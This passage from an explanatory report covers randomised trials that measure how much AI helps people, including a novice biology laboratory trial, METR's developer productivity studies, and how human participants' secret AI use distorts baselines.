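This works in chess because the rules decide who won. If two systems write competing legal briefs or safety proposals and people pick the winner, the result again depends on those people's judgement. The best available check may then be to have experts investigate samples of the model's disagreements and agreements with the answer key, without knowing which answer is whose. If the experts often change their minds in the model's favour after seeing the reasons for both answers, the model's score under the original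 key was too low. This check can't detect ability that experts fail to recognise even when it is explained to them.

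## Trials that compare people with and without AI

A human baseline shows how a model's work compares with people's, but not how much better people do with the model's help. Employers considering AI tools need to know that, as do governments that fear AI will help amateurs make weapons. Researchers can measure it with a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI. The people without AI, called the control group, show how well the assisted group would have done without it. The result is the difference between these two groups, rather than between people and the model, and researchers often call it "uplift". *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies, notes that the term is a misnomer because AI doesn't always improve people's work.

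How much a model helps people can differ widely from how well it performs alone. Suppose people score 75% on a test and a model scores 80%. If people overrule the model whenever it disagrees with them, they still score 75%, so the uplift is zero. A model that scores only 60% could raise their score to 85% if it points out mistakes that they then recognise.

Random assignment also makes some faults less harmful. Confusing instructions affect both groups, so much of the error cancels out. But random assignment doesn't help if the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails.

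### Novices in a biology laboratory

That problem affected the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet.

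Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

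Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. The results rule out that difference, since the interval for the difference extends only to 6.9 points in AI's favour, but they don't rule out that ratio. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't enable large numbers of novices to finish the work in eight weeks. It is weak evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of success, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

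Other results suggest some benefit. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

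As the trial went on, participants with AI came to think it helped less than they had expected, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Why a virology test gave a different impression

Results from the Virology Capabilities Test had suggested that models of this generation could be a great help. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and people or models must pick out every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test's developers found that the best model outperformed 94% of virologists, even on questions within their specialities.

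This comparison measures a model against experts, whereas the laboratory trial compared novices who had a model with novices who didn't. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can answer virology questions better than a virologist and still add little to a novice's work.

Zhang and colleagues ran a study that falls between the two. They gave novices written biology problems, with or without AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, which put them above the specialists' 22.2%. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

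AI helped much more on written questions than in the laboratory, likely because laboratory work includes steps that a written question leaves out. An expert who writes a question describes the fault precisely and includes the relevant details. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that the cells look unhealthy, describe them or send a picture, and then carry out the advice by hand. Forty percent of the laboratory participants with AI never uploaded an image. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, errors that beginners would have had trouble spotting. Weaker models in the laboratory study can't explain the difference, since both studies used models from mid-2025. Nor can a complete inability to use chatbots, since the novices in Zhang's study gained a lot from them.

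This explanation is still tentative. Only ten people did the written tasks in Zhang's study, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of following a random order. They may also have been better at using chatbots than Hong's participants, because some had experience evaluating language models.

Even on written questions, people often failed to make full use of AI. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%, so they would have scored almost twice as high by copying that model's answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

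Developers still use the virology test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places Beam among the best models on the test's text-only questions, for which it gives an expert score of 21.1%. It adds that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Current models are far more capable than those in the laboratory trial, so only a new trial could show how much they would help a beginner.

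### Developers who thought AI made them faster

METR's first trial with software developers is the best-known case of AI appearing to make people worse at their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, and the random assignment couldn't affect which tasks they had listed.

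Developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, while the developers would believe it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

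The developers' predictions of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). But the developers were wrong about the effect of AI, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their code contributed to the slowdown. This fits METR's finding that maintainers fix a project's problems much faster than contractors do. When developers work that fast without AI, it can save them little time, and any time they spend checking its suggestions is a larger share of the total. Developers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

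The trial's interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, but it describes a small group of developers in an unusual setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that repeated trials could find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even without any progress in AI, if the effect of AI varied as much between populations as effects do in medicine and economics. The first trial is therefore much stronger evidence that people can misjudge AI's effect on their work than that AI slows developers down in general.

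### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The table gives the estimates from METR (2026), with a minus sign where AI saved time.

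| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer estimates rules out zero effect. But the change from +19% to −18% is harder to dismiss as luck. If the intervals are 95% ones and the two estimates are independent, a change this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. (They aren't fully independent, because the same ten people contributed to both.)

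AI probably saved more time than these figures suggest. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose AI cuts the time for 30% of a developer's work by half and the time for the rest by 5%. The true saving is 18.5%, but if the developer holds back the first kind of task, the trial will measure only 5%.

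METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

A survey avoids the refusals, but respondents may again misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, the median worker reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

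People also change what they do when they have AI, which makes "how much faster?" ambiguous. For example, suppose an analyst spends one hour of a 40-hour week making charts, then gets an AI that makes charts ten times as fast. The same work now takes 39.1 hours, a gain of about 2%. But if the analyst now spends two hours a week on charts, that week's work would have taken 58 hours without AI, a gain of 45%. The gain in value is probably somewhere in between, because the extra charts weren't worth making before.

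### Participants who use AI without saying so

Secret use of AI is harder for researchers to detect than refusals, and it affects ordinary human baselines as well as trials. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise scientific abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. This estimate can't be applied directly to other tasks or to workers today, because summarising is an especially tempting task to hand over and chatbots have since become much better and more popular.

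In more recent trials, some participants used AI even though they knew they weren't allowed to. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found 3 cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings, or about 6%. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI, and another 7 didn't answer the question. These rates are much lower than the one for crowd workers, but both trials supervised people far more closely than most online studies do.

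The effect on a baseline is simple to calculate. Suppose that people would score $H$ without help, a model scores $M$, and a fraction $u$ of participants copy the model's answers. If the people who copy are otherwise no different from the rest, the measured baseline is

$$B=(1-u)H+uM,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M-B=(1-u)(M-H).$$

With $H=60\%$, $M=90\%$ and $u=40\%$, the baseline rises to 72%, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 18. Detecting the smaller lead takes about 2.8 times as many participants. If the model is worse than people, copying lowers the baseline and makes people look less able than they are.

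Combining workers' answers doesn't solve the problem. If 40% of workers copy the same model, copied answers will be the majority in 32% of groups of five. Researchers who use the majority answer as the answer key will then be grading the model partly against its own answers.

Correcting the score afterwards requires a good estimate of $u$. A measured baseline of 72% implies an unaided score of about 63% if a third of the participants copied, but only 57% if 46% did.

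Secret AI use in the control group dilutes a trial's result in a similar way. If a fraction $t$ of the assisted group and a fraction $c$ of the control group use AI, the measured effect is roughly $t-c$ times the effect of using it. Developers in METR's first trial used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to, and on perhaps 6% of the others, so the 19% slowdown would correspond to about 24% on tasks where they did use it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, even if all 11 people who admitted using AI or didn't answer had used it as much as the assisted group, the effect would have shrunk by only 14%, so cheating can't explain why the trial found so little difference.

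### Keeping the control group unaided

Hong and colleagues took the strictest precautions. They kept the two groups in separate rooms and blocked AI tools on the laboratory's network and the devices they provided. They also blocked email and messaging so participants couldn't ask friends for help. These precautions work well during supervised sessions, but participants can still use a chatbot at home. The precautions are also far too expensive for a typical benchmark.

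Screen recording lets participants work from home, but someone has to watch the video. METR staff labelled 143 hours of it, which covered only 29% of the time developers spent working. A recording also doesn't show whether someone is using AI on a phone. Monitoring keystrokes takes less work, but participants can get around it by retyping a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it.

Researchers can also remove the motive to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate, with no bonus for good answers. But people paid this way may not try very hard. Bonuses encourage both effort and cheating, so they are safest where researchers can watch participants closely.

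The meaning of "unaided" is also becoming less clear, because ordinary search engines now include AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to a view without them. Becker and colleagues banned chatbots but let developers use any search engine. A study that blocks the summaries measures the value of all AI help, while one that allows them measures what a chatbot adds to a modern search engine, which may be the more useful comparison for an employer. Based on their interviews, Paskov and colleagues proposed common conventions for control groups, among other solutions.

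Even perfect enforcement of a no-AI rule wouldn't recreate the way people worked before AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have lost practice may be slower without AI than they were a few years ago, which would make AI's benefit look larger. Baselines from before ChatGPT avoid both this problem and secret AI use, but they exist only for older tests.

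Another solution is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. But the control group used Opus 4.6, so the result doesn't show how either group would compare with people who have no AI.
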